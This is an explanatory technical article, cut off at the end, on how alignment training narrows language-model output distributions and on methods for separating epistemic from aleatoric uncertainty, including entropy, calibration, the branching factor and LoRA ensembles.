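# How Fine-Tuning and Alignment Training Change Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Language Models

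## What epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty mean in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers use those probabilities to judge how sure the model is, but the probabilities mix two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or training could reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* remains however much the model learns, because the question or the data allow several answers. Some researchers call them model uncertainty and data uncertainty.

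Most publicly used language models are trained further after they first learn to predict text, and this training usually concentrates probability on fewer continuations. The concentration may mean that the model has learned something, that it has overfitted its training examples, or that it no longer gives weight to acceptable answers. The output probabilities can look much the same in each case, so anyone measuring the change needs a few definitions first.

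### Next-token probabilities and entropy

The last step of the network, a softmax layer, turns internal scores into one probability per token in the vocabulary, as Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, explain. The software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

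P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, start from this product and point out that a vocabulary of K tokens allows K^L possible answers of length L. For 50,000 tokens and a ten-token answer, that is about 10^47 answers, which is too many to sum over. Researchers therefore either work with a sample of answers or look at one token position at a time.

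Entropy condenses a distribution into one number:

H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. Two equally likely outcomes give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and a 90/10 split gives 0.47. For a fixed set of outcomes the maximum comes when all are equally likely, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) describes as the least informative prediction. Many papers, Malinin and Gales's included, use natural logarithms instead, which makes every figure about 31% smaller. It is an easy thing to miss when comparing two teams' results.

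### The order of the training stages

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text, which produces the *base model*. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes this stage as adjusting the network's weights to maximise the sum of log P(next token | preceding tokens) over that text. This objective is a logarithmic score, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists as strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true frequencies. If people continue a sentence in one way 60% of the time and in another way 40% of the time, the base model does best by assigning them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

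*Alignment training* is all the training after pretraining that makes the model follow instructions and preferences. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example answers for a task or style. The model still learns to match the frequencies in its training data, but that data is now much smaller and more uniform.

*Preference training* uses judgements of which answer is better. The two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), which was derived from RLHF and needs less computation. Both push the model towards responses that a judge scores higher. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these methods, notes that the judge may be a person or a small model that predicts human preferences. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR),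 the model attempts a task such as a mathematics problem, and the attempts that an automatic checker marks correct are rewarded. RLVR can only change how often the model makes attempts that it already sometimes makes. Both preference training and RLVR reward an answer for how good it is, not for how often people would give it. This weakens the pressure that tied the base model's probabilities to real frequencies, so there is no general reason to expect the probabilities to keep their old meaning.

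Two well-documented open pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, run SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). However, the *Olmo 3* (2025) report also covers reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference training in reasoning and agent work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers tend to alternate between training and testing until the model meets its specification. A claim that "alignment" changed a model's uncertainty therefore means little without knowing which stages separate the two *checkpoints* (saved copies of the model) being compared.

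### A fair coin and a Swahili word

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty by asking whether a flipped coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would assign 50% to each answer in both cases. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary would remove it. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, since it would remain no matter what books or data the person had, and a model that assigned 99% to heads would be worse than one that assigned 50%.

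Aleatoric uncertainty is everywhere in text. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, use the opening "The color of the sky is" as an example. A good model spreads its probability over several colours, and better training data would not change that. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) adds dialogue and storytelling, where one prompt has many valid continuations that share hardly any wording. For epistemic uncertainty, Balabanov and Linander imagine giving the opening "Large language models are" to a model whose training text is older than the concept. In a real example, Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the seventh decimal of the square root of 2, and it answered 6 instead of 5.

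A single prompt can involve both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, consider the request "Tell me about digit 5641 of π". The reply "That is 7" may have a low probability because the model has not learned the digit (epistemic uncertainty) or because many other replies are also good, such as a remark that the digit is odd (aleatoric uncertainty). The probability alone is not enough to tell which kind of uncertainty is responsible.

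The source of uncertainty matters when an agent can wait, refuse or find out more. An ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, as Lin and colleagues note, while a missing fact calls for a search or for handing the matter to someone else. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report an argument, common among Bayesians, that an agent who must decide now can ignore the source because only the total uncertainty affects the decision. The distinction matters even more during development, because extra training data on a topic can reduce epistemic uncertainty, whereas training that lowers a correct estimate of aleatoric uncertainty damages the model. The boundary between the two types depends on what one holds fixed. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) repeats an example in which overlapping classes may separate after someone adds a second measurement. Researchers also dispute whether a two-way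 split is well defined at all.

### Splitting the total with several models

The standard way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is to compare several models that have learned from the same data and fit it about equally well. If they give different answers to a new question, the data was not enough to determine the answer, and the uncertainty is epistemic. If they all give the same spread of probabilities, the spread probably comes from the data itself, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

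To put numbers on this, take M models, an *ensemble*, and average their probabilities for each outcome. The entropy of that average is the *predictive entropy*, which stands for total uncertainty. Then compute each member's own entropy and average those. The decomposition is

predictive entropy = mutual information + average member entropy

The average member entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty. *Mutual information*, the remainder, measures how far the members disagree and is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It is never negative and is zero exactly when all members give the same distribution. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising the split in 2018 and Smith and Gal with popularising it. In theory, the average covers every setting of the model's weights, and each setting counts in proportion to how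 plausible it is given the training data. In practice, researchers approximate this average with a handful of models, obtained for instance by repeating the training from different random starts.

In the second row of the table, two models, A and B, answer a yes/no question. A assigns 0.9 to "yes" and B assigns 0.1, so their average is 0.5 and the predictive entropy is 1 bit. Each model on its own has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

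| A's probability of "yes" | B's probability of "yes" | Predictive entropy (bits) | Average member entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Hüllermeier and Waegeman interpret mutual information as how much we would learn about which model to believe if we were told the true answer. If both models give "yes" a probability of 0.5, the answer doesn't help us choose between them. If model A gives "yes" 0.99 and model B gives it 0.01, hearing "yes" raises our belief in A from 50% to 99%, and we gain nearly one bit of information.

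The rows can also be read as successive checkpoints in a training run that produces both models in parallel. Over the first three, total uncertainty stays constant while its makeup shifts from entirely aleatoric to almost entirely epistemic. A team that logged only this total, the predictive entropy, would see no change. A team that logged only model A would see its entropy fall from 1 bit to 0.08 and might well mistake this for learning, even though the other model has become just as sure of the opposite answer.

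Between the third and fourth rows, the models come to agree and total uncertainty falls sharply. Both components are also lower than in the second row. This is successful learning if the right answer is "yes". If the right answer is "no", both models are now confidently wrong, but the table would contain the same numbers because the calculation doesn't use the true answer. Two models could become confidently wrong in this way by learning from the same mislabelled example, or from a reward that favours decisive answers. If the question was about a fair coin, the first row was already correct and every later row is worse.

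Mutual information detects an ensemble's lack of knowledge only where its members' predictions differ, and models with the same architecture and training data can make the same errors. Johnson and colleagues fitted an ensemble to a large sample from a simple artificial process, part of which varied too quickly for the models to follow. In that part, the members converged on a confident but incorrect prediction, and the estimated uncertainty was low.

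### Why one model's entropy cannot be split

With a single checkpoint, the average is the same distribution as its only member, so the mutual information is zero for every question. Lin and colleagues point out that the formula then assigns all of the entropy to aleatoric noise, including the part that reflects missing knowledge. For example, a single model that assigns 0.5 to "yes" for both the coin and the Swahili word has 1 bit of entropy in each case.

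Ordinary test data, with one label per input, cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) shows why with a medical example. Suppose a model assigns a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast to every X-ray scan in a group. The scans may all be ambiguous, in which case the uncertainty is aleatoric. Or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, and the model can't tell which are which, in which case it is epistemic. If each scan gets one doctor's verdict, about half the verdicts will be "cast" in either case, however many scans are collected.

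A second, independent verdict on each scan would show whether the scans are ambiguous, because the two doctors will disagree half the time if they are and always agree if the scans are clear. Johnson and colleagues use this idea to train a model to predict pairs of answers, where it can see one answer before predicting the other. Suppose a coin is equally likely to favour heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time. The model should assign heads a probability of 0.5 before any flip and 0.82 after seeing one head. The size of this change measures the model's uncertainty about the coin's bias, so for a coin it knows to be fair, the probability stays at 0.5.

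When second answers are unavailable, a stronger model can be used instead. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) finds tokens on which a small model is uncertain and runs the same text through a large one. It classifies the small model's uncertainty as epistemic if the large model is confident, and as "aleatoric-like" otherwise. The second label is hedged because the large model may also not have learned the relevant information. The split is only as reliable as the assumption that the large model has learned most of what there is to know.

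### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

Entropy and mutual information are computed from a model's probabilities alone, while calibration also depends on whether its answers are correct. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, so of 50 answers with confidence 0.8, about 40 should be correct. The confidence can be a probability computed from the model's outputs or a figure that the model generates as text.

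*Expected calibration error* (ECE) summarizes this in one number. To compute it, we group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, suppose a model gives 100 answers. Sixty have confidence 0.9 and 45 of those are right, so their accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. The other 40 have confidence 0.6 and 24 are right, so their accuracy is also 0.6 and the gap is zero. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

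ECE depends on how answers are grouped by confidence. Suppose one group holds equal numbers of answers at confidence 0.82, of which 92% are right, and at 0.98, of which 88% are right. The group's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the two errors cancel and add nothing to the ECE. Lin and colleagues warn that the number and width of the groups can change which method scores best, so an ECE reported without those details is hard to use.

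*AUROC* measures how well a score separates two groups, here right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving every confidence would change the ECE but not the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidences.

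Neither ECE nor AUROC rewards low uncertainty in itself. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions, gets 70% of them right, and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.7. Its ECE is zero and its entropy is 0.88 bits per question. Its AUROC is 0.5 because a constant confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. If training raises that probability to 0.99 on every question without changing any answers, entropy falls to 0.08 bits, but ECE rises to 0.29 and accuracy stays at 70%. Conversely, a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to each outcome of a fair coin toss has the highest possible entropy and perfect calibration, and training can't improve its predictions.

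Calibration does not distinguish the two uncertainties either. In the X-ray example, a prediction of 50% is calibrated in both worlds, and Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that ordinary calibration concerns only total uncertainty. ECE and AUROC, as used here, also need someone to mark each answer right or wrong, which suits questions with one correct answer but hardly suits a prompt like "The color of the sky is". A language model can therefore have a good ECE on factual questions even if it has stopped assigning any probability to most of the colours.

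## Measuring how concentrated a model's outputs are before and after alignment training

When entropy falls after alignment training, the first step is to measure how much it fell. This requires only one copy of each checkpoint, because the measures below describe total spread without separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They can disagree even about whether spread rose or fell.

### Token entropy and answer probability

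*First-token entropy* is the entropy of the model's distribution over the first token of its answer. Computing it takes one forward pass per prompt and no sampling. It covers the whole answer when the model must reply to a multiple-choice question with a single letter, but very little of a free-text answer. A chat model that starts nearly every reply with "Sure" has a first-token entropy close to zero, even if the rest of the reply varies widely from sample to sample.

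*Average token entropy* also covers the later positions. We sample an answer, compute the entropy at each position given the tokens already chosen, and take the mean. Another sampled answer may give a different mean, so we need to sample several answers for each prompt.

*Sequence probability* is the probability of one whole answer, and it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a fifty-token answer 0.005. Many researchers therefore average the log-probability over the tokens. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) points out that averaging amounts to assuming that uncertainty does not depend on length, an assumption with little theoretical support.

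### Deriving the branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, summarise concentration with the *branching factor*, the effective number of next tokens open to the model at each step. They start from the entropy of the whole output, which is the sum of the expected entropies at its N positions:

H(output) = H(token 1) + H(token 2 | token 1) + … + H(token N | tokens 1 to N−1)

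A fair choice among K outputs has an entropy of log₂ K bits, so K = 2^H. For an uneven distribution, 2^H is the effective number of outputs, meaning the number of equally likely outputs that would have the same entropy. Now picture generation as a tree in which every token choice is a fork. A balanced tree with B branches at each fork has B^N complete paths. Setting B^N equal to 2^H gives

B = 2^(H/N)

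The branching factor, B, is the exponential of the average token entropy. Using natural logarithms and e instead of base-2 logarithms and 2 gives the same B, so differences between teams' values don't come from the choice of base.

Differences in the branching factor B compound with each token. Over five tokens, a branching factor of 12 gives 12⁵, or about 249,000, continuations, while a factor of 1.2 gives 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Reducing B from 12 to 1.2 lowers entropy from 3.58 to 0.26 bits per token.

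The branching factor is an average, so it doesn't show where in the output the choices occur. Yang and colleagues give an example with outputs of two tokens. Model A has two possible first tokens, each with two possible second tokens. Model B has four possible first tokens, each with only one possible second token. Both models have four equally likely outputs and a branching factor of 2, but the first-token entropy is 1 bit for A and 2 bits for B.

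The branching factor also depends on how the tokenizer splits text. Four equally likely words give a branching factor of 4 if each word is a single token, but 2 if each word is two tokens with two equally likely options at each step. Raw values from different model families are therefore not comparable. Yang and colleagues compare families only by the ratio of the base model's branching factor to that of its aligned version, which uses the same tokenizer.

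### Estimating it from sampled answers

Yang and colleagues estimate the branching factor from a sample of answers. For each answer, they average the entropy over all positions. They then average these values over the answers to each prompt, take the exponential, and average the results over prompts.

Computing an entropy requires the probabilities of all candidate tokens at that position, which becomes expensive for long answers. The log-probability of the answer needs only the probabilities of the tokens that the model chose. Above a threshold length, Yang and colleagues therefore replace the average entropy with

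−(1/N) log₂ P(answer)

The substitution works because entropy is defined as the expected value of −log₂ p for a token drawn from the distribution. With a 90/10 split, −log₂ p is 0.15 bits for the likelier token and 3.32 bits for the other. Weighted by how often each token occurs, these values average 0.47 bits, which is the entropy. At any one position, −log₂ p can differ from the entropy, but the difference averages zero whatever tokens came before. Differences at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, so the variance of their average over N tokens is at most C/N, where C is a bound on the variance of a single difference. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that this average exceeds ε in either direction is at most C/(Nε²), which goes to zero as the answer gets longer.

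In a test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the spread of the log-probability estimate fell to a practical level within about 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues recommend using exact entropies up to a threshold of 20 to 50 tokens. The argument holds only for answers sampled from the model itself, under the same settings used to compute the probabilities, so it does not apply to human-written reference answers. It also covers only the entropy along a single answer, so each prompt still needs many answers. The estimated entropy kept rising as the sample grew from 4 answers to 64, because small samples tend to miss rare outputs with high entropy. Absolute values are therefore best read as lower bounds, while ratios between similar models are more robust.

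### Semantic entropy

All the measures so far treat two wordings of one answer as different outcomes. *Semantic entropy* is computed over meanings instead. In an example from *Semantic Uncertainty*, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 1.36 bits. The first two answers mean the same thing, so their shared meaning has probability 0.9, and the semantic entropy is 0.47 bits.

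Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. Sample ten answers at temperature 1. Temperature is a setting that sharpens the distribution below 1 and flattens it above 1.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. A separate language model judges entailment.
3. Add up the probabilities within each cluster, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute the entropy.

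A discrete version replaces the probabilities with the share of answers in each cluster, so it also works when a model's developer does not release probabilities. With ten answers, its value cannot exceed log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy over wordings. Its weak point is the step that clusters answers by meaning. In one case the model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, and the method counted these as different meanings. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of error detectors, keeps the clustering rule but uses a different entailment model from some earlier implementations, so semantic entropy scores from different teams may not be comparable. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also has a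 semantic entropy of zero, which is a particular problem with aligned models.

The measures can give different results. Suppose training changes the model in the Paris example so that it always begins with "It's" and continues with "Paris" or "London" with equal probability. The table treats each word as one token and ignores the token that ends the answer.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
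|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | 1.36 bits | 0 bits |
| Average token entropy | 1.09 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Branching factor | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |

The model has become less certain about the capital of France, yet three of the five measures report concentration.

In real models, too, variety of wording can rise while variety of meaning falls. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3. They measured variety of wording by counting distinct word sequences, and variety of meaning by the average distance between embeddings, numerical representations of what a text is about. On story prompts, variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final reasoning model, while variety of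 meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judged by word sequences alone, the stories would seem to have become more diverse with training.

### How far alignment training narrowed the Llama models

Yang and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of Llama-2 (13 and 70 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 and 70 billion). The models answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, wrote about a topic while avoiding banned words, and continued news articles, short stories and strings of random tokens. The news articles were from January to July 2024, after the models' training data ended. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 50 outputs at temperature 1 with top-p truncation at 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 0.9.

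The base models' branching factors were roughly two to five times those of the aligned models. At the opening positions, alignment training often cut the branching factor close to tenfold, from about 12 to about 1.2. It had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt. In further tests on Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2, the aligned versions' outputs were also more concentrated, although the effect was weakest for OLMo-2.

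OLMo-2 has public checkpoints from between the training stages, so Yang and colleagues could measure how much each stage lowered the branching factor on the story task. In the 7-billion-weight model, SFT lowered it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-weight model, SFT lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In a separate open pipeline, SFT lowered the factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF) then lowered it to 2.17. No single stage consistently caused most of the narrowing in these results.

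The branching factor also tended to decline from the start of an answer to its end, in both base and aligned models. This happened even when the models continued random strings, which have no subject matter to narrow the options. To test why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped at that point, then generally fell again as the model added its own text. They conclude that the range of likely continuations narrows as a model conditions on what it has already written, and that alignment training lowers the branching factor overall and makes its early decline steeper.

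### Whether the narrow paths were already in the base model

Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment training mostly steers a model towards paths the base model already had. On this view, the base model's predictions are already narrow after an opening such as "Sure", and training makes such openings likely.

In a "nudging" experiment, the base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer, but the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word whenever the base model's likeliest token had a low probability. Most of these interventions came early in the answer, and the branching factor then dropped quickly on general instructions and more slowly on MMLU. The base model's weights never changed, so it must already have been able to make narrow predictions after this kind of text.

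The design exaggerates the effect to some extent. The smaller model inserts words exactly where the base model is uncertain, so the procedure removes high-entropy choices regardless of which words it inserts. The choice of words still seems to matter, since random tokens raised the branching factor in the earlier experiment. A better comparison would insert the same number of ordinary words in another style. It would also help to check the content of the answers, because the outputs of a nudged base model and an aligned model can be equally concentrated on different answers.

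In the substitution experiment, the aligned models' outputs stayed much more concentrated than the base models' after the random tokens, and they narrowed again faster. This counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis, that alignment training only changes how answers begin, because replacing the beginning should then remove most of the difference between the two models. The evidence supports the claim that base models contain narrow paths, but it doesn't show that alignment training only selects them.

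### What to hold fixed when comparing checkpoints

The comparison of Llama models changed both the training and the prompt format, because the aligned models received their official chat templates, which wrap the user's text in markers that show who is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) kept the weights of five aligned models fixed and compared the full template with the bare instruction. The bare instruction gave more diverse answers in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one story task, the average distance between answers was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Token entropy over the first 50 steps was also lower with the template. Some of the gap between base and aligned models may therefore come from the template.

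A sensible design gives the base and aligned models the same bare instruction, then runs the aligned model again with its chat template. The first comparison isolates the effect of the changed weights, and the second run shows what users will get. However, removing formatting does not undo all of the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues made the Olmo reasoning models answer without their usual reasoning text and report that diversity did not recover, although their results vary by task. On summaries of Reddit posts, diversity of meaning rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, but some of this diversity may come from worse summaries.

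Changing the temperature can make a model's outputs look more concentrated without any training. Lowering it from 1 to 0.6 turns a 90/10 split into about 97.5/2.5 and reduces the entropy from 0.47 to 0.17 bits. A low temperature can also hide a real difference between models. At temperature 0.6, on science questions from MMLU, Yang and colleagues measured branching factors of 1.31 for Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its aligned version. They found the twofold to fivefold gap at temperature 1, and a developer who samples at 0.6 may see hardly any of it. Each developer's recommended settings are a poor basis for comparison because the temperatures can differ. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every Olmo 3 checkpoint at 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base version is 1.

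Truncation distorts the size of a change in entropy. Suppose training raises the probability of the most likely token from 0.85 to 0.91, and each remaining token has a probability of 0.01. The full entropy falls from 1.20 to 0.72 bits, a drop of 40%. With top-p truncation at 0.9, the first distribution keeps six tokens and has an entropy of 0.44 bits, while the second keeps one token and has an entropy of zero, so the drop is 100%. If the full probabilities are available, it is better to compute entropy before truncating and to report the truncated figure separately.

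Because the branching factor declines over the course of an answer, a checkpoint that writes longer answers will look more concentrated. For example, two checkpoints might both have an entropy of 2 bits at each of the first 50 positions and 0.5 bits at each later one. If one stops after 50 tokens, its branching factor is 4. If the other writes 200 tokens, its average entropy is 0.875 bits and its branching factor is 1.8, though the two have the same entropy at every position they share. Cutting all answers to the same length corrects for this. Yang and colleagues did so when they compared reasoning models, which write at length, with models that answer directly, and the reasoning models were still more concentrated at every length.

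Plotting the measure by position also helps, because a single average can't show whether a fall is confined to the opening words. Even then, the 20th token may belong to a preamble in one checkpoint's output and to the answer in the other's. Scoring both checkpoints on the same fixed text avoids this mismatch, but unexpected text raises the branching factor, so whichever checkpoint is less likely to produce that text will look less concentrated.

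### Concentration, knowledge and correctness

Olmo 3's outputs became similarly concentrated on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, but accuracy rose only on GSM8K. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, variety of meaning fell by 70% between the base model and the final reasoning model, while accuracy rose from 56% to 93%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, variety fell by 79% and accuracy fell from 10.0% to 8.6%. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers lowered TruthfulQA accuracy further, to 6.9%, because the model's answers had become concentrated on the misconceptions.

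Even the gain on GSM8K is weak evidence of new knowledge. The base model gave at least one right answer in 16 attempts on about 95% of the problems, and the final model did about as well by that standard. The gain was in how often a single attempt succeeded.

When a checker can grade answers, developers can measure how much of the drop in diversity comes from losing wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all answers and then among correct ones only. On the HumanEval programming problems, less than 10% of the drop remained among correct answers, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% remained, so most of the drop came from losing acceptable alternatives. Stories and contested questions have no such checker, so a lower branching factor on them could equally mean better answers or fewer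 acceptable ones.

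## Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty: ensembles, Bayesian adapters and cheaper estimates

A single checkpoint's output probabilities give only the total uncertainty. To separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, most methods vary the model's weights and check whether the answer changes. They usually vary only the weights of a small added component, because training several full copies of a large model takes too much compute. Other methods vary the question or use a stronger model as a reference.

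### LoRA ensembles

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) adds a small trainable correction, called an adapter, to some of a model's weight matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. If W is an original matrix with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned model uses

W + αBA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant. The rank r is small, often 8. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

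Adapters this small make an ensemble affordable. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, worked with LLaMA-13b, which takes up 25 GB on disk, while each adapter takes up 30 MB. Their procedure, with the uncertainty split added as a last step, is as follows:

1. Draw a different random A for each of M adapters and set every B to zero, so that each member starts as an exact copy of the base model.
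2. Train each adapter separately on the same fine-tuning examples.
3. Load the base model once and run each question through every adapter in turn.
4. If the question has fixed options, rescale each member's probabilities so that they sum to one over those options.
5. Average the members' probabilities and split the predictive entropy as before.

Wang and colleagues averaged the predictions of five members to improve accuracy and calibration, but did not decompose the uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) applies the full decomposition to the members' next-token distributions at each position of a generated answer. All members must score the same preceding text, or the calculation compares predictions for different positions. With K members, the mutual information can't exceed log₂ K, which is about 2.3 bits for five.

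*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) describes a shortcut for estimating epistemic uncertainty over whole answers. It takes the most likely answer from each of five adapters and computes the semantic entropy of those five answers. This ignores the probabilities each adapter assigns. Suppose there are only two adapters, and one gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 while the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Their most likely answers differ, so the shortcut gives 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, but the mutual information is only 0.0003 bits because almost all of the uncertainty is within each adapter.

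The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is valid if the ensemble members are a fair sample of the weight settings that fit the data, and if each member's spread of answers matches the real variety of answers. Small fine-tuning sets with one answer per question can violate the second condition. A member that has memorised its examples will have low entropy even on an ambiguous question, so the aleatoric estimate will be too low. This matters when tracking both estimates through training, as Balabanov and Linander did.

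An ensemble of M members requires M training runs and M passes through the model per question. Monte Carlo dropout is a variant that takes less compute because it needs only one adapter. Dropout switches off a random part of the adapter's input at each training step. It stays on when the model answers, so repeated passes give different predictions.

### Bayesian adapters

A Bayesian adapter replaces an ensemble's separately trained members with a probability distribution over the weights of one adapter. We draw perhaps ten sets of weights from it and apply the same decomposition. The ideal distribution is the *posterior*, which gives each weight setting a probability according to how plausible it is after training. Nobody can compute it exactly for a language model, so each method approximates it. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur et al., 2026) implements and compares most of the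 methods below.

The *Laplace* approximation starts from an adapter that has already been trained and assumes a bell-shaped distribution around its weights, with covariance

Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

F is the curvature, meaning how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move, and λ sets how tightly the weights are held in place before any data are seen. Suppose λ is 1 and the curvature is 99 along one weight and 0 along another. The variances are then 0.01 and 1, because the data constrain the first weight but not the second. A question whose answer depends on the second weight therefore gets high epistemic uncertainty. To calculate that uncertainty, the method treats the model's raw scores as linear in the adapter's weights and computes JΣJᵀ, where J lists how much each score changes per unit change in each weight. The approximation requires no further training, but it fails if good weights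 lie in several separate regions or if the scores are strongly nonlinear in the weights. It also needs far more memory than the other methods, and that need grows quickly with model size.

BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by backpropagation) learns the distribution during fine-tuning. Each entry of A has a mean and a standard deviation, and each training step uses a fresh random draw:

W + B(A_mean + A_sd × noise)

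The training objective rewards high probability on the right answers and penalises distance from a fixed prior distribution. Without the penalty, training would tend to shrink the noise towards zero, since noise makes the examples harder to fit. The strength of the penalty therefore affects the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. BLoB assumes that the entries of A vary independently and that B has no uncertainty. BLoB takes one training run, and Samplawski and colleagues used ten draws per question. A related method, ScalaBL, learns only r standard deviations per layer instead of one for every entry of A.

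*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both A and B random. It generates each from a much smaller random matrix and uses a *normalizing flow* (an invertible network that reshapes a simple distribution) so that the smaller matrix's distribution can differ from a bell curve. If that distribution collapses to a point and the remaining noise goes to zero, the method becomes ordinary LoRA. It adds about 0.42 million parameters and takes about 1.2 times as long to train. The paper reports reductions in ECE of up to 84%.

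The *Bayesian-LoRA* experiments also used label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability (here 0.1) away from the labelled answer. This can improve calibration by itself, and it distorts the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. If the 0.1 is shared equally among four options, a model that learns the targets perfectly has 0.5 bits of entropy on every question. The decomposition would count that entropy as aleatoric uncertainty even when only one option is defensible.

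*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of random quantities further. An adapter of rank 8 is a sum of eight simple components, and the method learns how often to switch each one on. It also averages over ten draws.

*Training-free Bayesianization* (TFB) adds noise to a finished adapter, with less noise in directions where the adapter has a strong effect. A binary search, which takes little compute, finds the largest noise level that keeps the loss on an anchor dataset close to its original value. Samplawski and colleagues allowed a change of 0.3% and used the fine-tuning data as the anchor. This tolerance determines how much the draws disagree, so different tolerances will give different mutual information for the same adapter.

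### The squared gradient norm

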